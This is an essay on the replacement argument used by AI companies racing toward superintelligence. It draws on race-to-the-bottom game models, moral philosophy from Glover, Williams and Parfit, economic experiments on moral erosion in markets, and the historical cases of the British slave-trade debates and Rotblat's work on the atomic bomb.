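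A company might say that its contribution to the race is too small to matter. The philosopher Glover (2003, the Polish translation of his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*) answers this kind of argument with an example. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Feeling guilty, they return another day and each take a single bean from every plate. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager this time, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it. There are only a handful of leading AI companies, so each one's share of the harm would be much larger than a hundredth.

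### What happens to careful teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects caution. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if another team's AI succeeds. Enmity ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

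A team that cuts its safety slightly has a better chance of winning but runs a greater risk if it wins. In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own safety. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Let *n* be the number of teams, *e* the enmity, *s* the safety level and μ the importance of capability relative to risk-taking. Cutting safety by a small ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The team wins with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss from the added risk is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that value is above 1, every team chooses complete safety.

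If μ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams choose a safety of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Three teams choose one third, and the risk is 67%. An extra team usually raises the risk, but it can lower it if each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For example, with enmity at one half and μ at 5, the formulas give a 3% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five.

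In Armstrong and colleagues' model every team has to race, but we can add the option of staying out to the case where nobody knows anyone's capability. If μ is 1 and enmity is one half, two teams already racing take every precaution, and an outsider can expect a payoff of 0.5. If it joins, all three teams cut their safety to two thirds and its expected payoff falls to 0.44, so it should stay out. With maximum enmity, the outsider gets nothing unless it wins, so it joins, even though this raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%. The model therefore supports racing when a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. It doesn't support the idea that the newcomer is safer, because all the teams have the same motives and none of them is "worse".

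A company might insist that it would never cut its safety. Suppose that one of two teams with maximum enmity commits to complete safety, and its rival believes it. With μ at 1, the rival's best reply is to choose a safety of about 0.82. The rival then wins two times in three, and the overall risk is only about 12%, instead of 50%. This is the best case in the model for staying careful while competing, and it resembles Anthropic's hope for a race to the top. But if the rival doesn't believe the promise and keeps its safety at one half, the careful team wins only one time in eight, and the risk is 44%. And if the careful team had never entered, the rival would have had no one to race and no reason to take any risk. Entering would look good in this model only if we added a rival that is careless even when it is alone.

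Alexander argues that being careful costs very little. In 2025 he estimated that the safety laws then under discussion would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, or 2% with the next round of demands. The United States had about ten times China's computing power, so it could still train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best. This is good evidence that testing and disclosure wouldn't make the United States lose the race. But it doesn't cover a company that finds it can't control its next model and has to wait a year. His figures also measure the lead over China, and a company that is a few months ahead of other American companies has much less room to slow down.

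### When a state should race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that stopping can be in a country's own interest, in reply to the objection that if the United States stopped, China would continue and win. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

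In their model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. The New Indian Express calls this figure a survey median, but it is the modellers' own estimate, based on several surveys of researchers. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. The cost of catastrophe, *C*, can be greater than 1, which allows a state to fear losing control more than it fears losing the race. The remaining two quantities are the size of the lead and σ, the uncertainty about who will win. Four outcomes, which they call worlds, are possible:

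| World | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | The states are close, and they fear falling behind more than catastrophe |
| Trust | Both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each will race if it expects the other to | The states are close, and catastrophe would cost more |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | One state has a clear lead, and the laggard fears catastrophe too little to stop |
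| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both fear catastrophe more than anything they could gain by racing |

A state whose rival is pausing should also pause if *C* is at least (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *q* − 1, where *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both behave alike. For two equally matched states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, this threshold is about 1.6. A similar formula puts the threshold for pausing even if the rival races at about 8.9. The two states are therefore in Preemption if catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, in Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. If *W* is 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

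The model therefore supports racing in Preemption, and also in Trust if the other side is going to race. In Trust, "China won't stop" is a good reason to race if it is true, but a state that says it often may help make it true, because the other side is making the same calculation. In Safe Harmony, it isn't a good reason even if true. Roussel and colleagues admit the room for a moratorium seems limited now, though they think it is growing. They expect more competitors would shrink it.

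The New Indian Express column says Amodei's September essay describes Subversion, because he wants to slow down while using export controls to stop China from catching up. It objects that, in the model, the laggard stops if it fears catastrophe more, not if it has fewer chips. That is correct, but the controls could still reduce the risk. If a frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning on equal terms pauses while the laggard races, the laggard wins 38% of the time and the risk of catastrophe is 5.7%. Doubling the frontrunner's lead reduces that risk to 1.1%, although the laggard still wants to race.

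In the equations, a state that pauses can still win, and if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely. So "pausing" here means building slowly enough to be safe, which would satisfy the conditional norm but not the prohibition norm. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that some team always wins. We therefore can't use either model to find out whether others would build superintelligence anyway, because both are based on the assumption that someone will.

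### Whether outcomes alone decide

Even if the forecasts are all correct and the company does lower the risk by building, Williams would say that this doesn't settle whether it should build. If only outcomes count, George is as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. Williams thought that this makes people responsible for too much, and that George can't reason this way and keep his integrity.

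The best case against Williams is that George's refusal may leave other people worse off. Glover discusses Solzhenitsyn's principle that even if lies fill the world, they should not do so through me. Glover admires people who live by this principle but doubts that it is always right to follow, because someone may feel better about himself while more people die. If a company could save millions of lives by building a dangerous machine before a worse builder did, it would be strange to refuse merely to avoid being responsible for the machine.

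Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter must also count the side effects of refusing. Glover points out that a scientist who turns down weapons work may find something more useful to do. Refusing on principle may also make such work slightly less respectable, and it lets him campaign against the work without seeming a hypocrite. If he takes the job and works as slowly as he can without getting fired, the constant pretence may corrupt the rest of his life. Glover concedes that these effects won't always be enough to justify refusing, for example if the scientist is obscure and poor and has a large family. The head of a leading AI company is in the opposite position, because the whole industry would notice a refusal.

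Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the clearest defence of discounting outcomes that others would have brought about anyway. Suppose I can save either J's life or K's arm, and I know that someone else will save J if I don't. I should save K's arm, because my saving J would make no difference to him. By the same reasoning, an act harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, which is what the replacement argument requires.

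Parfit objected to this view with an example in which X and Y shoot someone at the same time, and either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither made any difference, so on this view neither harmed him. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. He proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one by itself. Two companies that each say the other would have built superintelligence anyway are in much the same position as X and Y. However, in *What We Together Do* (1988), a draft he called very rough, Parfit withdrew this proposal and said that we never need to appeal to what we together do. So critics of the AI companies can use his example, but they can't claim his settled support.

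Katz, a philosopher who writes about consumers, offers another way to resist the argument. He holds that a purchase can contribute causally to a harm that would have happened without it, so the buyer can be complicit. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with engineering. Bridge engineers usually aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. An engineer whose bridge had a 10% chance of collapsing could not defend it by saying that a competitor's had a 20% chance. The comparison is imperfect because a town can choose to have no bridge, whereas the replacement argument assumes that someone will build superintelligence whatever we do. But it shows that we ordinarily hold builders to a fixed standard as well as comparing them with each other.

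### An exception that every competitor can claim

Glover pointed out that the scientist's excuse would also cover a hired killer, a gas chamber overseer at Belsen or a torturer in the South African police, since someone else would always take the job. This suggests that a society which always accepted the argument could forbid very little, though it doesn't prove the argument unsound.

The usual reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover reports an answer from the philosopher David Lyons, who says the question has to include the relevant circumstances. We should therefore ask what would happen if every scientist took a weapons job that an equally able scientist would otherwise take. Nothing would change, because the same work would get done.

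The argument works well when the other candidate will take the job whatever anyone says, but less well when the competitors are all using it about each other. Suppose the rule is "Nobody may build superintelligence unless someone else would build it otherwise." If every company builds, the exception covers all of them and nobody has broken the rule. The exception covers none of them if no company would build, but then they comply by not building. The rule is compatible with both a full race and complete restraint, so it gives the companies no basis for choosing between them.

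The word "worse" would limit the justification only if an independent judge, rather than each builder, decided who was worse. Proportionality would also limit it, as it limits self-defence. A company that builds only because of a rival has a reason to keep up with that rival, but not to go faster than it needs to. This limit is weaker if two companies each think they need a small lead, because they can't both be ahead.

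Parfit's discussion of fishermen suggests a more reliable limit. Each does better by catching more, whatever the others do, but if they all catch more, they all do worse. One of his solutions is for each to promise to hold back if all the others promise too. A careful company risks little by joining such an agreement, because the promise doesn't bind it unless its rivals join. If the agreement is available and enforceable, a company that refuses to join can no longer say that its rivals leave it no choice. Parfit thought such problems were hard to solve when the parties share no government, and gave the spread of nuclear weapons as an example. Companies in the same country share a government, so they have less excuse than the United States and China for failing to agree.

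### What soundness implies for the norm

If the argument is sound for some company, that company is claiming a real exception to the rule, and people can accept its defence without giving up the rule. Acceptance by governments or employees therefore doesn't by itself support the normalizing reading, because they may have been persuaded by a good argument. To support that reading, we would need to see them accept the argument from companies that don't meet its conditions, or stop asking whether the conditions hold.

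Even if the argument is unsound, an executive who makes it may believe it and feel bound by the norm he thinks he has permission to break. In the numerical example, a few percentage points in quantities that nobody can measure determined whether building helped or did harm. Someone who wants to build will tend to choose the estimates that favour building, much as Shannon's leaders interpret vague norms in their own favour.

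Even a sound argument can weaken a norm if people apply it too freely. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a course guide to Glover's essay, explains the worry that if people thought seemingly wrong acts were acceptable when they made no difference, they would use bad arguments of this kind to excuse terrible behaviour. Glover was willing to keep such exceptions secret if there were few of them. AI executives make the replacement argument in public, where less careful builders can use it too.

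## Experiments on excuses and moral norms

Economists have tested the replacement argument in experiments that vary whether somebody else would do the harm and keep everything else the same. In a series of such experiments, *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) tested whether people act more selfishly when a competitor could step in, and whether a social norm against the selfish act makes any difference. The paper calls the justification "if I don't do it, someone else will" the replacement excuse.

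The working paper *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reported that participants did not use the excuse when there was a norm that the selfish act was immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant could do so in their place. In an earlier talk, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic* (2015), Bartling said that people facing a clear norm behave as if they focus only on their own conduct. That is roughly how Williams thought George should decide about the weapons job.

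The claim was weaker by publication. The 2023 abstract says only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the effect of the excuse. The pattern is suggestive, but later experiments give reason to doubt that it holds generally.

If the finding does hold, it counts against the simplest version of the view that the argument confirms a norm, because participants in these experiments relied on the argument when they had no clear norm to restrain them. An executive who builds superintelligence because his rivals otherwise would is behaving like those participants.

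But acting on an excuse is different from stating it. The experimenters inferred the excuse from people's choices, while executives state theirs to journalists, employees and senators. A norm could make people less willing to act on the excuse but make those who do more eager to explain themselves.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 executives would build superintelligence if there were a norm against it, and that 9 of those 10 would publicly justify themselves. Without the norm, 60 would build it and 6 of them would offer the same justification. Learning that an executive is building it then favours "no norm" by six to one, and learning that he also justifies himself favours "norm" by nine to one. Together they favour the norm by only 1.5 to one, because the evidence from the building cancels most of the evidence from the justification. Anyone whose starting estimate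 already accounts for the building should count only the justification.

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes two people who voiced the same excuse in very different ways. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, opposed a motion to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia, telling members of parliament that other Western countries would happily fill the gap, with nothing like the same scruples or respect for humanitarian law. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for helping to hide Enron's losses, said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it", and compared the excuse to one for murder. Fastow plainly accepts a norm against what he did. Johnson accepts a standard for how to sell arms, which is much less than accepting that Britain shouldn't sell them.

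### Mice and groups of eight

The best-known experiment on markets and morals is Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), in which people could earn €10 by letting a mouse be killed. When they decided alone, 45.9% took the money. In markets where each person could make at most one trade, the figure was 75.9%, as Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman report in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024).

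A market changes many things at once, including bargaining and the example of other traders, so Falk and colleagues tested replaceability on its own. They recruited 252 people, mainly students, and showed them a video of mice being gassed. Then 124 of them decided alone whether to save one mouse or take €10. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who took the money got €10 whatever the others did, but if even one person took it, all eight mice were killed. Group members decided without knowing what the others had chosen.

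In this arrangement a person is pivotal, meaning her choice decides the outcome, only if the other seven all refuse the money. Significantly more people took the money in groups than alone, even though a pivotal person in a group was deciding about eight mice instead of one. People took the money more often when they thought they were less likely to be pivotal.

Every mouse in the groups died, but that doesn't show that people behaved worse in groups. One taker was enough to kill a group's mice, so nearly all of them would probably have died even if people had acted as they did alone. At the 2013 rate of taking the money for people deciding alone, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would have had no taker. At that rate, a member who refused would have had about a 1.4% chance of saving the mice, so the excuse that someone else would take the money was accurate. The arithmetic is much the same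 for any technology that one builder is enough to create. If six companies each had an even chance of holding back, independently of one another, all six would do so less than 2% of the time.

The experimenters could have made a replacement argument themselves, because the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have been gassed without the study. Participants learned this only afterwards.

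In a second experiment, people chose between taking €10 for themselves and donating €15 to a charity for children with cancer. They again chose more selfishly in groups. When they repeated the experiment, those deciding alone donated about as often as before, while those in groups became more selfish. In one version, people decided in turn, and almost nobody donated after learning that someone before them had taken the money.

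The AI companies are closer to this last version, since each can see the others building. But in the experiment, the first selfish choice guaranteed the children's loss, so refusing afterwards achieved nothing. A company that sees a rival building superintelligence can still affect how fast the race goes and how it ends. People who treat a rival's start as though it had settled the outcome will give up too early.

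### A norm that survives while everyone breaks it

The finding that markets erode morals is disputed. Ziegler and colleagues describe two main criticisms. Falk and Szech took falling prices in their markets as further evidence of erosion, but Sutter and colleagues showed in 2020 that prices can fall without moral erosion. Falk and Szech also compared a single decision made alone with repeated decisions in a market. When Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir had people repeat both kinds of decision, the difference between them disappeared. In another study, of fair and unfair products, Swiss consumers made the fair choice 14 percentage points more often alone than in a market, but this gap was not significant in every analysis.

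Ziegler and colleagues thought that these markets left out the feature that matters for the replacement argument. If each trader can make only one trade, a trader who stays out reduces the total number of trades, so she can't tell herself that somebody else will make hers. They therefore built markets in which traders could tell themselves this.

Each market had five buyers and five sellers, who traded anonymously. Every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF, enough to vaccinate two people against measles. In the first kind of market, each trader could make one trade. In the second, each could make up to three, for a total of fifteen trades. The third also allowed fifteen trades, but any trader could make all of them, so if one person refused a trade, another could make it. The first trades were worth more to the buyer and seller than the amount of the donation, but the last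 ones gave them only 20 cents to split.

| Market | Trades made, as a share of what purely selfish traders would make | Traders who tried to make the 20-cent trades |
|---|---|---|
| One trade each | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three trades each | 78.3% | 32% |
| No limit | 99% | 83% |

Only 9% of the people in the unlimited market would cancel a donation for 20 cents when they decided alone.

Ziegler and colleagues also measured the norm. They asked participants how socially appropriate it was to take €1 instead of giving €1.50 to UNICEF, and paid them for matching the most common answer in their session. This measures what people think others think, which is closer to a shared expectation than a private opinion is. Across all the experiments, 841 of 1,022 people rated the act inappropriate when someone did it alone. They judged it a little less harshly in a market. But people who had just traded in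 the unlimited market condemned it about as much as people from the other markets did, so the norm had survived even though people had stopped complying with it. One participant wrote afterwards that the selfishness had almost made them cry.

In the unlimited market, nearly everybody did something that most of them thought wrong. This counts against a simple argument for the normalizing reading, that racing must have become acceptable because every leading company does it. It also undermines any confidence that a norm against building superintelligence would restrain companies that accepted it.

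The result doesn't fit the 2017 version of Bartling and Özdemir's finding, in which a norm was enough to stop people using the excuse. The strength of the norm may explain the difference, but participants in the vaccine markets on average called the act at least "somewhat" inappropriate, so perhaps only an even stronger norm would have stopped them. The market could also matter, because participants saw others trade round after round. An abstract for a later experiment, *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, concludes from the earlier studies that the excuse depends strongly on both the norm and whether people believe their own choice decides the outcome. On either explanation, a vague duty of care would do little to counter the replacement argument.

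### Whether there has to be someone worse

The traders in the unlimited market might have kept trading because a few unscrupulous people would have made every trade that the others refused. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by forming markets only from people who cared moderately about the donations, and telling them so. These traders still made 99.8% of the possible trades. In the original unlimited market, 72% of the people who cared more than the median tried to make the 20-cent trades, compared with 94% of those who cared less.

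So the excuse worked even though no one worse was involved. Each trader needed only to expect that the others would trade, and the others did trade, partly because they expected the same of her. Similarly, careful AI companies could all keep building just because each expects the other careful companies to build, even if they blame a reckless rival or an authoritarian state.

Beliefs of this kind can cause the behaviour. In another pair of markets, Ziegler and colleagues told some traders about an earlier session in which 8.5 people on average had tried to make a certain late trade, and told others about a session in which nobody had. The second group expected about 3.7 fewer people to be active, and those in it whose turn it was to make the first offers were 26 percentage points less likely to try to trade. The effect shrank in later rounds as traders saw what was happening in their own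 market, so news of other people's restraint would probably not have a lasting effect if it turned out to be wrong.

Ziegler and colleagues conclude that removing the worst traders may achieve little if others can replace them, and that limiting how much each trader can do is more promising. They doubt, for example, that dissolving Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, will end the opioid crisis. They also warn that a cap on the total, with permits that traders can buy, may crowd out moral restraint, because a permit that one buyer declines goes to another. For AI, the equivalent of an individual limit would be a limit on each company's largest training run, because a rival couldn't use whatever part of the limit a company left unused.

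Trading had some effect on people's values. After the markets with three trades each or no limit, participants deciding alone valued a €1.50 donation about 20 cents less than they had before. They also overestimated how selfish their peers were. People who infer others' values from their actions in a race will tend to conclude that nobody objects, and this could erode a norm over several years. But the sessions lasted less than two hours, and the drop was as large after three trades each as after unlimited trading, so the experiment doesn't show that the excuse caused it.

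### Hearing the excuse from someone else

The normalizing reading is about what happens when people hear the argument, but in these experiments people were actually replaceable and nobody argued with them. Holzmann (2026) tested the effect of hearing the argument in a survey experiment with Alexander Danzer, reported in the doctoral thesis *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*. They asked 2,408 people, chosen to represent the adult population of Germany, to make three choices between a cheaper product and one with lower carbon emissions: an ordinary or an organic cotton shirt, apples from New Zealand or from Germany, and a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. The purchases were imaginary, but for a fifth of participants one choice had real consequences. If they had picked the cheaper product, they received the price difference. If they had picked the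 one with lower emissions, a donation cut emissions.

One group received no extra text. A second read neutral information, for example that other customers could buy the shirt and that shops usually throw unsold stock away. A third read the same information plus a replacement excuse, that "if you don't buy it, someone else might". A fourth read the same information plus what Holzmann calls a waste excuse, that the product might be thrown away if they didn't buy it. The table shows the share of people who chose the higher-emission product without any text, and the change in percentage points after each text.

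| Choice | No text | Neutral information | Replacement excuse | Waste excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shirt | 36.3% | +4.6 | +7.2 | +12.2 |
| New Zealand apples | 22.5% | −0.8 | +1.9 | +8.2 |
| Flight | 29.5% | +3.6 | +6.7 | +12.4 |

The replacement excuse made people significantly more likely to choose the shirt and the flight than no text did. But its effect was not significantly larger than the neutral information's, so the excuse itself may have added little.

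The texts also changed what people thought others would accept. On a scale from −2 (very inappropriate) to 2 (very appropriate), the replacement excuse raised the rating of the ordinary shirt by 0.24 and of the New Zealand apples by 0.25. It lowered the rating of the German apples, the better choice, by 0.14. This is, on a small scale, the pattern that the normalizing reading predicts. Holzmann relates it to earlier work by Cristina Bicchieri and colleagues, among others, on people who distort their beliefs about norms to keep a good opinion of themselves.

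But the neutral information also raised the ratings of all three higher-emission products, by 0.13 to 0.16, and the excuses did not raise them significantly more. If this carries over to AI, a news report that several companies are close to superintelligence might make building it look more acceptable, even if no executive defends it. It would then be hard to separate the normalizing effect of the justification from that of the race itself.

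The waste excuse was the only one whose effect on choices clearly exceeded that of the information. It also lowered people's moral costs, measured by how large a price difference they needed before giving up the greener product. One to two weeks later, people who had read it were still more likely to choose the flight and the New Zealand apples, without reading it again. Amodei's sentence about not building AI lists the lost benefits before the authoritarian powers. Throwing away a shirt is very different from forgoing a cure for cancer, but the experiment suggests that talk of what we would waste may influence an audience more than talk of rivals does.

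Correcting people's beliefs about each other did little to reverse this. Participants had guessed, for example, that 48% would choose the New Zealand apples, when only 25% did. In the second survey, Holzmann and Danzer told some of them the true figures. This partly restored people's intentions to live more sustainably, such as by heating their homes less, but had almost no effect on their choices. So polls showing that most people oppose a race to superintelligence might change people's stated intentions before changing anything else.

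### Whether replaceable people ask for a rule

A company that says its rivals force it to build should welcome a rule that binds them all. Ziegler and colleagues similarly expected that their traders might support limits on everyone, because the traders disapproved of the outcome they were producing.

Holzmann ran a separate experiment that gives some reason for doubt. Participants could buy up to two products that caused carbon emissions. In one version there was only one buyer, and in the other a second buyer could buy whatever the first one left. Participants then voted on a carbon price. Being replaceable lowered support for the price by about five percentage points when the revenue went to the state, but had no significant effect when it went back to participants or to environmental projects.

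Support was lower among people who expected the carbon price to work well. Holzmann suggests that they may have thought it unfair to shut others out of the market, but the experiment couldn't confirm this. First buyers also didn't rush to take both products before others could. Total purchases rose mainly because second buyers took what the first had left. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that people trapped by competition will ask for a way out. This means we learn more when an executive asks for a binding limit on his own company than we would if everyone in his position could be expected to ask for one.

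### From twenty cents to a fortune

The participants in the mouse and vaccine experiments were mostly students, and the vaccine traders usually went home with about €20. The executives have fortunes and reputations at stake. It isn't obvious whether this makes them more or less willing to violate a norm. More money is a greater temptation, but most of the traders would cancel a child's vaccination for a share of 20 cents. Concern for his reputation could restrain an executive if the people watching him disapprove of building, or push him to build if his investors and colleagues would disapprove of stopping. The traders were anonymous, so they had no reputation to protect and no one to persuade. Their choices therefore don't show how often people voice an excuse in public or whether they mean it.

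Another difference is that traders knew exactly what each deal cost UNICEF, while the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe is disputed. An executive can therefore choose an optimistic estimate of that chance as well as an excuse, and may need the excuse less.

The experiments also test only half of the replacement argument. In the mouse and vaccine experiments, a replacement did the same damage as the person replaced, so refusing was at worst pointless. AI executives also claim that the replacement would do more damage, so building superintelligence themselves would protect people. This could be more persuasive than the version the traders acted on, and people who would feel guilty about acting because "it makes no difference" might feel proud of acting because "better us than them". The experiments don't measure how much more persuasive it is.

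Ordinary people who accept a norm can break it once they believe that others will, and changing that belief changes what they do. This makes it plausible that executives could sincerely disapprove of a race to build superintelligence and still take part in it, but it doesn't show whether any particular executive disapproves.

Researchers could test the normalizing reading directly by studying the argument's audience. They could describe an AI company that builds superintelligence to one group of people and a company that gives up on it to another, include the argument about a worse rival for half of each group, and ask how much blame the company deserves. If the argument only reduced the blame for building, people would be treating it as grounds for an exception to a rule. If it also made them blame the company that gave up, it would be helping to create a rule in favour of racing.

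## Historical cases: the slave trade, the atomic bomb, landmines and torture

Historical cases can show what an excuse does to a norm over decades, which laboratory sessions are too short to do. For example, British members of parliament made the replacement argument about the slave trade in 1792 and were still making it in 1805, two years before Parliament abolished the British trade.

### "The French will not abolish"

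When the British campaign against the slave trade began in the 1780s, the trade was legal, profitable and respectable. At first its defenders mostly denied that it did much harm. Norris, a delegate of the Liverpool merchants, told the privy council that the captives' quarters on the ships smelled of frankincense and lime juice, and that the crew encouraged song and dance. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in the House of Commons, replied in 1789 that sailors forced the captives to dance, sometimes with the lash, and that one captive in eight died on the crossing.

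On 2 April 1792, William Wilberforce and the prime minister, William Pitt, both spoke for immediate abolition of the slave trade. By then the House of Commons had received 508 petitions for abolition, according to the *Debate on a Motion for the Abolition of the Slave-Trade* printed that year. Pitt observed that nearly everyone who had spoken that night now accepted abolition as the ultimate aim and disagreed only about when and how. As the norm against the trade grew stronger, its defenders had shifted from saying that it was harmless to saying that this was the wrong time to stop it.

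One reason for waiting was the replacement argument. Pitt thought people seldom stated it openly but that it had "a very wide influence". He attributed it to members who called themselves friends of humanity but complained that "the French will not abolish,—the Dutch will not abolish", and so wanted to wait until other nations joined Britain or set an example.

Pitt first answered that Britain should give up so criminal a trade even if others kept it. He also asked how the trade could ever end if every nation waited for the others. He argued that Britain was more deeply involved than any other country in Europe, and that others were more likely to follow its example than another country's. If Parliament examined the evidence and then let the trade continue, foreign governments could cite that decision to defend their own trade, and Britain would have to answer for their crimes as well as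 its own.

He then disputed the forecast. France was unlikely to expand its trade, he said, because its colony of Saint-Domingue, which had taken three quarters of the slaves that French colonies imported, was in revolt. The Portuguese, Dutch and Spanish relied on British ships to carry slaves for them. To replace Britain, they would have to find one and a half to two million pounds, and British merchants could move into whatever business they neglected as a result. Pitt was arguing that the leader's withdrawal would remove much of the capital that kept the race going. Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race leaves out this possibility, because in it somebody always wins.

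Pitt also described how a norm can lead to an excuse. Many people outside Parliament were convinced that the trade was unjust. He feared that this conviction had led some of them to suppose that only an irresistible necessity could have made anyone permit it, and that this belief had produced "a sort of acquiescence". If he was right, the confirming and normalizing readings describe two stages of one process, in which people feel that a practice is wrong, infer that there must be a compelling reason for it, and stop objecting.

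The House inserted the word "gradually" into Wilberforce's motion by 195 votes to 125, and passed the amended motion by 230 to 85. Pitt had congratulated members on condemning the trade, but agreeing that it must end some day required very little of them, and British ships went on carrying slaves for another fifteen years. Historians still argue about Henry Dundas, the home secretary who proposed the amendment. Mullen's *Henry Dundas* (2021) discusses him as the "great delayer" of abolition. The Henry Dundas Committee for Public Education on Historic Scotland, which defends him, replies that Wilberforce's motion would certainly have failed without the amendment, and suggests that the wars with France may have made the delay inevitable. In June 1806 a speaker quoted in African Business' *Slavery* (2011) reminded the House that even the man most anxious to prolong the trade had proposed to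 end it in 1800.

In 1805 Wilberforce introduced another bill to abolish the slave trade. In the debate, recorded in Hansard's *Slave Trade*, three opponents predicted that other nations would take over the trade. General Gascoyne said that if Britain abandoned it "it would go into other hands", and offered to prove that five American vessels were already loading for it. Mr Brooke asked whether there would be "one slave less". Sir William Young, who admitted to a personal interest, said that Britain could abandon the trade but not abolish it. He also made a version of the "someone worse" argument, suggesting that African masters treated their slaves with greater inhumanity than West Indian planters did.

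The three conceded very different amounts. Brooke said that the British colonies might not suffer so much if all the colonial powers gave up the trade together, so he at least described a condition that would weaken his objection. Gascoyne asked what claim Africans had on British justice or humanity at all. He made the replacement argument while openly denying that Britain owed the victims anything, which makes him a counterexample to the simplest form of the confirming reading. Abolitionists had put him on the defensive, but his speech doesn't show that he felt bound by their norm.

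The House shelved that bill by seven votes, but in 1807 Parliament abolished the British trade by a large majority. By then the war had made the forecast less plausible. The Royal Navy had driven most French and Spanish merchant ships from the Atlantic, and the United States was about to ban the import of slaves. A law of 1806 had also stopped British traders from supplying foreign colonies, which its sponsors could present as hurting the enemy. So we can't conclude that the excuse failed because of the norm alone, since rivals were temporarily unable to take Britain's place.

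When peace returned, the opponents' forecast proved partly right. Traders under other flags, chiefly Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish, carried roughly three million more Africans across the Atlantic before the trade ended in the 1860s. But Britain now had a reason to stop them. When its government agreed in 1814 that France could resume the trade for five years, British petitioners reproached it, declaring their "grief and dismay" in a petition recorded in Hansard. In 1792, members of Parliament had cited the French trade as a reason to keep the British one.

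Britain's opposition to the slave trade was also a costly signal. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that suppressing the trade cost Britain nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. But Britain could send warships after the traders who replaced its own, and no AI company has comparable power over its competitors. Pitt's answer therefore applies better to a government that controls much of the supply of chips and capital than to a single company deciding whether to withdraw.

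### The German bomb

Unlike the people who made this excuse in the slave-trade debates, who were already involved in the trade, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat needed an excuse before he could start work on the atomic bomb. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls that the idea of a bomb occurred to him in February 1939 and that he tried to put it out of his mind, because he thought scientists had no business making weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that German scientists might not have the same scruples. After Germany invaded Poland, he decided that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He says this argument allowed him to still his conscience.

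Rotblat was justifying his work mainly to himself, and the norm he felt bound by was his personal idea of what science is for. Other physicists may have shared it, but nobody enforced it. Governments had older rules against attacking civilians, which both sides were breaking with air raids by 1944, but nobody had made a rule about atomic bombs, which didn't exist yet.

Rotblat's excuse held only while Germany might build an atomic bomb, and it began to fail soon after he joined the Manhattan Project, the Allied programme to build the bomb, at Los Alamos early in 1944. The American effort was so enormous that he doubted Germany could match it during a war. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at dinner that March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked but stayed, because he couldn't be sure that the Germans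 wouldn't find a shortcut. According to The New York Review of Books, he decided to leave when he heard that an American intelligence mission had found evidence in Strasbourg that Germany had no large bomb project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Even Rotblat kept working for most of a year after he had begun to doubt his reason for being there. He told the historian Martin Sherwin, in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, that fear of the Germans was the only reason he had worked on the bomb. He had a clear condition for stopping, but he still found grounds to wait because he could not quite rule out a German bomb. Executives whose competitors do secret research face much the same uncertainty and have far more to lose by stopping.

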